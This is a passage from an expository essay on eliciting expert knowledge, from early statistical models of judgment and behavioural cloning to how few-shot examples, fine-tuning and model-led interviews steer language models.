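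Goldberg attributed the models' advantage to the psychologists' inconsistency. People get bored, tired or distracted, and judge the same case differently on different days. A weighted sum applies the psychologist's usual policy the same way every time. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with the predictions of their own model. If the differences had all been random error, the psychologist's accuracy would have been about 0.24, compared with the model's 0.31. Sound judgments that a weighted sum cannot express added about 0.04, which still left the psychologist less accurate than the model. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, much of the inconsistency canceled out. The average scored 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 scored by a model of those averaged ratings.

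These results don't show that the psychologists added up weighted scores in their heads. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of the same data, found that more complicated models fit the ratings better. A model can also outperform the judge it imitates without capturing much of how the judge decides. Dawes argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that even weighted sums with random weights can be more accurate than real judges, provided each fact counts in the right direction.

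A study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon found a similar result. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of students. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with those ratings, although that figure comes from only 23 students.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, doctors recorded the features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the recorded features did. The soybean pathologists may have had the same difficulty, since their rules included the right signs but often put the diseases in the wrong order.

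Dawes knew of one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies correctly 74 percent of the time and their models 72 percent. But most of the models did better than the officers after Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios.

Copying an expert's decisions also has a drawback, because it removes the expert's random errors but keeps the consistent ones. A formula that Goldberg had derived with the help of the actual diagnoses scored 0.44, far above the typical model's 0.31.

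### Copying pilots

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues applied induction to a continuous skill, rather than to single answers such as diagnoses and ratings. This approach is known as behavioral cloning. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, following a set plan from take-off through several turns to landing. The simulator recorded about 90,000 control actions, along with data such as the aircraft's speed, altitude and heading.

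A successor to ID3 then built decision trees from the records. The pilots flew the same plan in different ways, so the program built a separate set of trees for each pilot, with one tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. A take-off tree for one pilot pulls the stick back firmly if the aircraft is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise keeps the stick level.

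The resulting autopilots could fly the whole flight plan and flew very smoothly. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) attributes the smoothness to pruning small branches from the trees, which seems to have removed the pilots' slips and corrections. Goldberg found something similar with the psychologists. Behavioural cloning also let researchers record a skill without interviewing anyone about it. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) describes such control skills as ordinarily tacit, and the induced rules as symbolic versions of them.

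However, the trees were often large and hard to understand. They also linked situations to actions without representing the pilot's goals. When the aircraft got into a situation unlike those in the records, the autopilot could fail entirely.

The researchers had to make many decisions before induction could start. They divided the flight into stages and wrote by hand the code that switched between them. They also had to estimate the pilots' reaction time. A pilot who pulls the stick is responding to what the aircraft was doing a second or more earlier, so pairing the action with the aircraft's current state would teach the program to react to the wrong state. Bain and Sammut acknowledge that no one can know exactly what the pilot was responding to.

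### One example, several rules

The pilots supplied thousands of examples, but someone who wants a computer to take over a small office task would rather supply one or two. Maulsby's *The Turvy Experience* describes a 1990 study of programming by demonstration, in which a user performs a task and the computer works out how to continue. A researcher behind a screen played the part of the program, called Turvy, and followed rules about what such a program could infer. In the main experiment, eight people taught Turvy to edit a bibliography.

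In one task, a user called Kate was making a heading for each entry out of the author's surname and the last two digits of the year. For the first entry, she copied "Agre" and typed "88". Turvy then proposed typing "88" for the second entry too. That rule fit her example, but Kate had meant the last two digits of each entry's date, and she had to point to them before Turvy got it right.

The surname caused more trouble. Turvy inferred that it should copy the word before the first colon, which worked until an entry had several authors and Turvy picked the last author's surname. Kate corrected it, and the rule became the word before the first comma or colon. Turvy then picked "S." from "Michalski R. S." and, later, "Lehn" from "van Lehn". When Turvy prompted Kate to explain why she had selected both words, she said that they made up the author's last name. Her explanation was correct, but Turvy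 couldn't use it because it could recognize punctuation and capital letters but not names.

Users found it easiest to deal with special cases as they came up, as McDermott had done with R1. Some first tried to give a complete description but soon gave up. Vague questions such as "What's different about this case?" confused them, but when Turvy guessed a rule, they almost always replied with the right feature. Because a person played Turvy, the study is better evidence about how people teach than about what software of the time could learn. Maulsby warned that the hidden researcher might have applied more intelligence than they realized.

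More examples reduce this ambiguity but may not eliminate it. Webb and Wells (1995), in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition*, point out that several rules may separate the same cases equally well, and that a learning program typically chooses among them arbitrarily. The choice may not affect the program's score on those cases but may still matter a great deal to the expert. Their system could therefore list the alternatives and let the expert choose. Choosing takes some of the work that induction was supposed to save, but judging a proposed rule is easier than writing one from scratch.

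### The work that induction left to people

Someone still had to choose the features, the facts that describe each case. Quinlan calls a set of features inadequate if two cases match on every feature but have different labels, since no tree can then classify both correctly. Suppose the clothing company's records gave the item, price and delivery date of each order, but not who caused the problem. Two complaints could have identical records but different replies, one with an apology and one without. Collecting more complaints recorded the same way would not help. Someone would have to realize that fault mattered, the kind of knowledge interviewers had struggled to get, and start recording it.

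Someone also had to choose the cases. Existing records cover common situations but may leave out rare ones. Quinlan notes that an expert can instead prepare a small set of teaching examples that avoids repetition and includes the rare cases. The expert then has to think of those cases, which R1's experts had trouble doing. Written rules have an advantage for rare situations because they don't require recorded cases. The public soybean file includes four further conditions with one to six training cases each, which earlier studies left out, reportedly because there were too few examples. A pathologist could still have written a rule for damage from a weedkiller.

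Mistakes in the labels also caused problems. In Quinlan's example of the Saturday mornings, changing one label out of 14 makes the smallest correct tree grow from eight nodes to 12, because the tree has to accommodate an exception that isn't real. Larger sets of cases cope better with random mistakes. When Quinlan replaced labels at random with a probability of 10 percent on a task with 551 cases, the error rate was 5.5 percent. But if an expert makes the same mistake every time, the program can't distinguish it from expertise. If the head of customer service at the clothing company always apologized to customers who wrote in capital letters, a program could learn that as part of the policy.

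## How can a few examples steer a language model?

The soybean program learned its rules from a few hundred diagnosed plants, and the program that copied pilots used about 90,000 control actions. Someone steering a language model may give it only four example replies to complaints. Four can be enough because the model has a prior, whereas ID3 started with no information about which features mattered.

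### Examples as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives one account of how this could work. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Short biographies usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognizes one can predict a nationality after a name. The paper calls such a hidden pattern a concept. Suppose a prompt consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". Few real documents look like that, but the concept from biographies fits all three lines and makes "Polish" the most likely next word.

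On this account, the model behaves as if it takes an average over all the concepts it knows:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor on the right is the probability of an output if a given concept is the right one. The second is the weight of that concept once the model has processed the prompt. The integral adds up the products of these two factors over all concepts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with evidence, sets the weights: p(concept | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept). Each concept starts with its prior, p(concept), and gains weight if it makes the examples likely. The examples shift weight among behaviors the model already has.

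The clothing company's complaints policy makes a small worked case, with invented numbers. Suppose the model has two possible behaviors. "Always apologize" has a prior of 0.9, because developers train assistants to be polite, and "apologize only when at fault" has a prior of 0.1. The company puts one reply in the prompt, to the customer who shrank a jumper, and the reply contains no apology. The probability of such a reply is 0.05 under "always apologize" and 0.9 under "apologize only when at fault". The new weight of the company's policy is

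(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67.

With a second reply of the same kind, it is

(0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.081 / 0.08325 = 0.97.

The averaging formula then gives the chance that the model will leave out the apology the next time the company is not at fault.

| No-fault replies in the prompt | Weight of "only when at fault" | Chance of no apology in the next no-fault case |
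|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Even a hundred replies to complaints where the company was at fault, such as the one about wrong-sized shoes, would leave the weight at 0.1, because both behaviors are equally likely to produce an apology. A useful example is therefore one that the unwanted behavior would be unlikely to produce, and a company that picks its examples from everyday cases may include very few of these. For the same reason, the company's four replies don't distinguish its policy from "apologize unless the customer is to blame", which is just as likely to produce all four.

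If a behavior has a prior probability of zero, no number of examples can make it more likely. Xie and colleagues saw something like this in small models trained on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, up to 64 examples. But when the examples came from concepts absent from the training documents, the models failed to learn from them.

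A comparison in *MachineLearningLM* (2025) shows how much the effect of examples depends on the model's prior. On a dataset called splice, a random forest, which combines many decision trees of the kind Quinlan built, scored 0.46 with 8 examples and 0.91 with 512. A Qwen language model given the same numbers of examples in its prompt improved only from 0.41 to 0.49. A few examples can replace hundreds when the language model can already do most of the task, but otherwise the older kind of induction may make far better use of the cases.

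### Is the Bayesian account right?

Xie and colleagues proved their result for an ideal predictor and documents generated in a simple, artificial way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result is not a theorem about ordinary prompts.

Some evidence from real models supports it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of how a persona answers yes-or-no questions. They predicted the chance that the model would answer as the persona would. Their formula adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the complaints calculation in another form, except that extra examples count for progressively less. On data not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98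 with the model's actual probabilities. However, the researchers chose behaviors they expected examples to bring out almost completely. A formula can also fit behavior well without describing what happens inside the model.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, concluded that it is not. To illustrate their test, suppose a model is given the results of 50 patients in a drug trial, where the order of the patients doesn't matter, and predicts the result of another. If the model is Bayesian, making up results for several more patients before predicting should on average leave its prediction the same, because made-up results contain no new information. In experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated this requirement in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short made-up sequences but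 drifted over longer ones.

Later studies clarify where models depart from Bayes' rule. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often started with poor expectations about a coin but revised them in a broadly Bayesian way after seeing flips. The flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which suggests that a careless example could override a written instruction. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) found that models gave less weight to older evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found that larger ones generally updated better and occasionally matched Bayes' rule.

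Whether the model reasons before answering also matters. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state probabilities as evidence came in. Models that answered at once gave probabilities far from those Bayes' rule gives, while those that first reasoned step by step came close to the exact answer on simple problems.

These results are compatible if the account is an approximation. For the clothing company, the calculation is a reasonable guide to which replies are worth adding, but its exact percentages mean little. It also gives two replies the same effect whichever comes first, though their order may matter in real prompts.

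### Do the answers in the examples have to be right?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found surprisingly little sign that wrong answers in the examples mislead a model. They should mislead it if examples are evidence about what the company wants. The researchers tested six language models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a text is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points.

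Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated text usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. When models predicted the answer directly, random English words as answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than random but valid answers did. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed what the questions looked like, which answers were available and how to lay them out. Using more than eight examples helped little.

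This fits part of the Bayesian account. If a model can already tell praise from complaint, the examples only need to show that this is the task. But under strict Bayesian inference, a run of wrong answers in the examples would also be evidence of a different task, and these models mostly didn't treat it that way.

Larger recent models can make more use of what the examples contain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Without examples, a model might count two legs on an edited picture of a three-legged peacock, because peacocks normally have two. The researchers added pictures of other animals, some with unusual numbers of legs, and gave the correct count for each. They set up similar tests for color, shape, direction and position.

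With 16 examples, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights gained 27.2 points on the edited pictures and only 2.9 on the normal ones. If the examples had only taught it how to format an answer, both scores should have improved about equally. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the gains were smaller and less concentrated on the edited pictures. Shuffling the answers made little difference to small models, much as Min and colleagues had found.

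Size can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 study included GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The tasks were also different. Min and colleagues used standard tasks, where a model's habits often lead to the right answer, while Wang and colleagues deliberately included cases where those habits lead to the wrong one. The complaints policy resembles the peacock case because the model's habit is to apologize and the company wants something else, so correct replies should matter a good deal. The correction can also go too far. On counting, the largest model's accuracy on normal pictures fell by 6.3 points.

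### Number, order and choice

By 2024, some models could accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds or thousands of examples. Using that many examples is called many-shot prompting. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested it in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) on tasks such as sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets.

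The choice of examples mattered most when there were few. On the bank messages, the researchers compared random examples with examples that shared words with the new message. The matched examples were 51.5 points better with one example in the prompt, but only 4.9 points better with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) similarly concluded from 18 datasets that the main difficulty with long prompts is collecting enough examples, rather than selecting the best ones.

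The order of the examples also affects a model's answers. In the small models that Xie and colleagues trained, rearranging the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percent. Bertsch and colleagues found that reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many predictions as reordering 10. But grouping examples with the same answer did more harm as the prompt grew, and it lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on one task with 1,169 examples. The clothing company would probably get better results by mixing replies that apologize with replies that don't than by putting each kind in its own block.

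Bertsch and colleagues also tested why extra examples helped. They restricted the model to processing each example in light of only nearby ones, but let it use all of them when answering the new question. Accuracy hardly changed. They took this as evidence that the model mostly finds relevant examples in the prompt, rather than combining all of them into a general rule as ID3 did. If so, a longer prompt helps largely because it is more likely to contain an example similar to the new question.

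The benefits of many-shot prompting are uneven. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which were among the strongest models of the time, 50 to 3,000 examples of a task with 151 categories. Accuracy leveled off early, and part of the gain came from the models answering less often with categories that didn't exist. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that more examples can lower accuracy. On a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 76 percent with 256 examples to 73 percent with 512. The best number of examples varied widely between models and tasks.

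Even when a prompt contains only a few examples, the choice of examples matters. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on whether one sentence follows from another. A few representative examples often did as well as a larger set, or better. When the prompt held a single example, the answer in that example significantly affected most models' accuracy. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) describes a test in which two small models extracted information from scanned forms. The prompt always held three examples, and the scores varied with which three were used. Sets of simple examples did worse than representative sets, and making the examples more complex did not steadily improve the scores. An organization that tries one set and gets poor results therefore can't tell whether examples don't work for its task or whether it picked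 the wrong ones.

### Examples in the prompt or in the weights

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples fine-tuning needs. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-weight model that had not been trained as an assistant, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They selected 750 pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and prepared the rest by hand, keeping the style of the responses uniform and the topics varied.

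People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same starting point on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from its initial training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. This is close to the Bayesian idea that examples select among existing behaviors. In further tests with a smaller model, scores rose with more varied prompts and better responses, but not with more examples alone.

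LIMA still lost to GPT-4 in most comparisons, and 6 of the 50 answers examined in detail failed to do what the prompt asked. The results also concern general helpfulness, where much of the improvement comes from answering in a consistent manner. When a task requires many fine distinctions, fine-tuning can need far more data. Bertsch and colleagues found that when examples were scarce, fine-tuning only a small number of added weights generally did worse than putting the same examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with many more examples than would fit in a prompt. On the task with 151 categories, neither form of fine-tuning did better than prompting with the same number of examples.

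For personal style, fine-tuning had an advantage even with very few examples. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, a method that uses fewer than ten demonstrations from a person. DITTO first fine-tunes a model briefly on the demonstrations. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts. Further training makes the person's answers more likely, as ordinary fine-tuning would, but also makes the model's answers less likely. The process repeats with fresh answers from the improved model.

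In one study, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails as demonstrations. They then compared emails written for new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. They also wrote their own instructions for GPT-4, so the researchers could test those against the demonstrations.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no examples | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's written instructions | 46.9% |
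| GPT-4 with the participant's emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of a small model | 55.5% |
| DITTO on a small model | 68.8% |

The four emails nearly doubled GPT-4's score, but a much smaller model did better after being trained on them. GPT-4's emails still contained phrases such as "hope this message finds you well." Shaikh and colleagues suspected that its default style was too strong for a few examples to overcome, or in Bayesian terms, that the prior was too lopsided for four pieces of evidence to outweigh. In separate tests on emails and blog posts, most of DITTO's improvement came from the first three or four demonstrations.

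The study is small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Most later experiments score labels and correct answers, so they don't show whether newer models are better at picking up someone's style from a prompt.

### When examples stop helping

The better a model already is at a task, the less examples can add. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares prompts with no examples to prompts with four examples on text classification. For GPT-5.2, the examples typically improved scores by 1 to 3 percent, and by nearly 4 percent on detecting sarcasm, a more subjective task. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often improved by more than 10 percent, although its score on sorting questions by type fell by about 4 percent. The larger gain for GPT-5.2 on the subjective task is encouraging for the clothing company, because whether to apologize is a matter of preference that a better model would not necessarily guess.

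Examples of reasoning help language models much less than they used to. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), strong models given eight worked solutions, which show the steps as well as the answer, did no better in most settings than when given none. The solutions mainly affected the format of the output.

In unfamiliar fields, the effect of examples varies by model. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) reports that 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions about materials science images from 52 to 74 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B got notably worse with examples.

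A demonstration can also improve one part of a job without improving another. *JustRUA* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled two robot arms with and without a record of one successful attempt at the same task. Over 42 attempts, the record cut collisions between the arms from six to zero and reduced dropped objects. But the arms closed on nothing 50 or 53 times with the record, depending on its form, compared with 47 times without it, so the record apparently helped the model organize the task but not grip objects.

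Examples can make a model less accurate even on problems it would otherwise solve. In *Absurd World* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, solved every puzzle in a set about absurd versions of the real world without examples, but its accuracy fell to between 88 and 98 percent when it was given examples, depending on the rules of the puzzle.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports the largest drop, with accuracy falling from 68.1 to 26.5 percent when examples retrieved from training problems replaced random ones. The retrieved examples were harder problems with much longer solutions, and the length itself impaired the model's reasoning. One model also had trouble telling the examples from the question it had to answer, and sometimes gave the answer to an example instead. Turvy made a similar mistake when it proposed typing Kate's "88" for the next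 bibliography entry. Kate saw and corrected the proposal, but an organization that sends a model's replies straight to customers would have to catch such errors in testing, by running the same cases with and without the examples.

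## Do examples pass on knowledge that experts cannot state?

Examples would be especially valuable if they carried knowledge that experts leave out when they explain themselves. The soybean experiment suggested that they could, since rules induced from the pathologists' diagnoses did better than the rules the pathologists had stated. *Large Language Models Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares what GPT-4o could work out from teachers' replies to students with what teachers had told interviewers.

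### Two accounts of the same expertise

Both the replies and the interviews came from an earlier project at Stanford. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents 700 excerpts from online math tutoring sessions with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake and the tutor's reply. The tutors were novices, so the researchers paid experienced math teachers to write better replies. In one excerpt, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says that ten are left. The tutor calls this a good try and awards a point. The teacher also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

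The Stanford researchers interviewed teachers using cognitive task analysis, the method that had led the surgeons to describe more steps. They met regularly with two teachers to discuss what the teachers noticed in each excerpt, how they wanted to react and why, and then checked the results with two other teachers. The resulting framework has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options. For example, the error might be a guess or a careless slip, and the strategy might be to give a hint or simplify the question.

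Cho and colleagues treated this framework as the experts' own account. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o 320 of the excerpts, each with the novice's reply and the teacher's, and asked it to extract the decisions that teachers make before they reply. GPT-4o produced eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and finish with praise. They also had GPT-4o write steps without seeing any excerpts, and extract a version limited to three steps.

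In the first study, GPT-4o replied to mistakes in new excerpts, guided by one of these accounts or by none. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored math wrote the replies. GPT-4o scored every reply out of 10 for usefulness, caring and how human it sounded. The table shows the average of the three scores.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies, compared with no guidance | Novices' replies, compared with the teachers' |
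|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.69 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without excerpts | +0.43 | −0.38 |
| Framework from the interviews | +0.47 | −0.31 |
| Three steps extracted from excerpts | +0.62 | −0.37 |
| Eight steps extracted from excerpts | +0.72 | +0.12 |

The eight extracted steps scored higher than the interview framework, by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.43 when novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. Cho and colleagues see this result as support for Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, and they see extracting the steps as a way around that problem.

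### What the excerpts added

Part of this knowledge was already in the model. The steps that GPT-4o wrote without excerpts did about as well as the framework that the Stanford team spent months developing with teachers. The fairest way to measure what the excerpts added to GPT-4o's replies is therefore to compare the eight extracted steps with the steps written without excerpts, a difference of 0.28 points.

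Novices given the extracted steps did better than those given the interview framework mainly because their replies were more caring. The two groups' replies were about equally useful. The extracted steps begin with acknowledging the child's effort and end with praise, whereas the framework lists encouragement as one option among many. About 60 percent of the replies from novices with the extracted steps opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40 percent from those with the steps written without excerpts.

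This was probably not hidden expertise. The Stanford researchers had asked the teachers to make the tutors' replies "more useful and caring", so GPT-4o may have partly recovered that instruction. The original tutors also used stock phrases such as "Good try", and the teacher's reply about the cookies was better because of the drawing.

There is some evidence that the excerpts also conveyed something about teaching math. In a June 2026 draft, Cho and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's replies were more useful and more caring with the extracted steps than with the framework. They also tested general advice for tutors of any subject, taken from a college's training pages, in place of the steps. The general advice scored about as well overall and better on caring, but the extracted steps scored better on usefulness. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training excerpts instead of reading 320 in its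 prompt, the extracted steps also scored better overall.

The framework may also be a poor record of what the teachers could have said. The Stanford researchers designed it for labeling decisions and deliberately made it independent of the math topic. It lists the options but doesn't explain when to use each one. Nobody had asked the teachers to write advice for a beginner, though Cho and colleagues call the framework "Human Best Effort". Teachers who wrote such advice might well have mentioned encouragement. The form of the guidance clearly mattered too, because when GPT-4o had to fit what it extracted into three steps, its lead over the framework fell to a nonsignificant 0.15 points in the first study and disappeared in the second.

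Everything GPT-4o extracted was in words, and any teacher could have stated the eight steps. At most, the experiment shows that examples can reveal knowledge that experts happen not to mention. Neither study compared replies prompted with the excerpts themselves to replies guided by the steps, so neither could show whether examples convey something that no description can.

### How far to trust the scores

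GPT-4o extracted the steps, wrote the replies in the first study, and scored the replies in both studies. The general pattern held when a Grok model did the scoring, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all three tasks. With the older and much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the extracted steps did worse than the interview framework.

Cho and colleagues also asked eight students who had tutored math to score a sample of replies. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o was better at judging tone than at judging whether a reply would help a child learn.

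More worryingly, GPT-4o scored the teachers' own replies only 0.04 points higher than its own unguided ones. By contrast, teachers in the Stanford project had rated expert teachers' replies well above GPT-4's, with averages of 1.02 and 0.51. They had compared each new reply with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing who had written either.

Differences between the studies may explain some of the discrepancy. GPT-4o is a newer model, and the Stanford researchers limited models to one sentence, while Cho and colleagues set no limit. Cho and colleagues also changed the definition of usefulness to favor replies that help children correct themselves over replies that give the answer. But if a judge gives expert teachers and an unguided model almost the same scores, those scores are weak evidence that expertise has been passed on. Neither project measured whether children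 learned more.

### With fewer examples

A set of 320 excerpts is much larger than what most people mean by steering a model with a few examples. The teachers in the Stanford project took about 2 to 10 minutes per excerpt, including labeling their decisions. At that rate, 320 excerpts would take between 11 and 53 hours, which could exceed the time PUFF required of its expert.

Cho and colleagues repeated the extraction with smaller sets, from 300 excerpts down to one. With one to three excerpts, the replies' scores were unstable and near or below those of the teachers' replies. Replies based on steps written without excerpts had scored about 0.39 points above the teachers', so using very few excerpts apparently produced worse guidance than using none. With larger sets, the replies consistently scored above the teachers', but the scores then leveled off, so adding more excerpts did not necessarily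 help.

The scores may be poor because GPT-4o turned peculiarities of those few excerpts into general principles. An unlucky choice of excerpts could also explain them, because the researchers tested only one set of each size, with each smaller set drawn from the next larger one. They repeated the extraction ten times for each size, but always on the same set.

This is a reason for the clothing company to be careful about asking a model to write a complaints policy from four replies that fit several policies. But the head of customer service could read the model's policy and object to it. If the company only puts the replies in the prompt, it won't see which policy the model has inferred until the model answers a complaint wrongly.

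### Language models as interviewers

A language model can ask experts for their knowledge instead of inferring it from their past work. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could find out what people wanted by questioning them for up to five minutes. The 388 participants gave their preferences about online articles, the ethics of stealing bread or the format of valid email addresses. Some wrote a short paragraph. Others answered GPT-4's open or yes-or-no questions, or judged cases that it made up. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

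The interviews beat the self-written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also took speed into account. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. A written paragraph can omit cases its writer would accept. In the email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions on this task slightly worse than they were with no information about the person. Only asking people to judge made-up cases clearly improved on that baseline. Similarly, R1's experts had remembered missing conditions once they saw a faulty diagram.

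These participants were reporting their own preferences, and five minutes is a short interview. But a longer one may not help if the questions are about the wrong things. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), DeepSeek models interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The interviewer asked ten open questions about different sides of a person's psychology, followed by three to five questions based on the answers. Participants then responded to 25 moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

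| What GPT-5 had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| The full interview | 40.0% |

Predicting the most common answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7 percent. Follow-up questions tailored to the person were no better than fixed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 453 of GPT-5's wrong predictions and in 85 percent of them found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types. Su and colleagues concluded that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies by which they decide.

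The dilemmas had no correct answers and the participants were not chosen as experts, so the result may not apply to specialists talking about their work. Still, an interviewer who wants to know how the head of customer service handles complaints should probably ask about a specific case, such as a late parcel, rather than about fairness.

Studies closer to professional interviewing are cautiously positive. *LLMREI* (2025) had models interview people about what a new piece of software should do. The models' interviews were close in quality to those of human interviewers, but did not consistently bring out every requirement. In a pilot study in *AInterviewer* (2026), people randomly assigned to a model wrote more in total than those assigned to a trained human interviewer, because the model took less time to write its questions. The human interviewers got slightly more specific answers (3.8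 versus 3.5), but the difference was not significant.

Researchers report weaknesses that are familiar from knowledge engineering. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns of shallow follow-up questions and summaries that omit relevant details, and recommends models only for short, focused, low-risk interviews. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), questions written by a model were broadly comparable to those written by people, but a question about potential partners missed an important consideration that an expert would have included. Interviewers can't ask about a consideration they don't know exists, and the expert may not think to mention it.

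*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that recent model-led interviews have produced responses comparable to those from human-led ones at substantially lower cost. Knowledge engineers had to ration their sessions with experts, whereas a company could have a model question every employee who handles complaints. As with the surgeons, some employees would mention what others left out, but anything they all left out would still be missing.

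### What a record of behavior leaves out

Inferring expertise from past work avoids the need for experts to explain it, but records of that work can leave out information the experts used. In the tutoring data, tutors and children often worked from a problem on a shared whiteboard, which the chat transcripts do not include. Only 122 of the 280 excerpts that Cho and colleagues set aside for testing contained the full problem, and they excluded the rest when scoring replies.

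Other organizations may not notice such a gap so easily. For example, a company's head of customer service may check a customer's order history before replying, and write a warmer reply to someone whose last two parcels were also late. If the company saves only the complaint and the reply, the warmth will look random. A model given these examples may ignore the warmth or link it to something else, such as the customer's tone. As with ID3, more examples recorded the same way would not help.

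A reply also doesn't show the judgment behind it. A teacher may ask a question to hint at a mistake or to find out what the child has misunderstood. In another excerpt, a child answers 15 − 6 with "it is 11?", and the teacher has to decide whether the child is guessing or has made a slip. Wang and colleagues tested how much these judgments matter by giving GPT-4 a type of error, a strategy and an intention for each excerpt before it replied. Teachers then rated the replies against the original tutor's on the scale from −2 to 2.

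| Source of the three decisions | Average rating of GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| No decisions supplied | 0.51 |
| An expert teacher | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 itself | 0.84 |
| Chosen at random | 0.26 |

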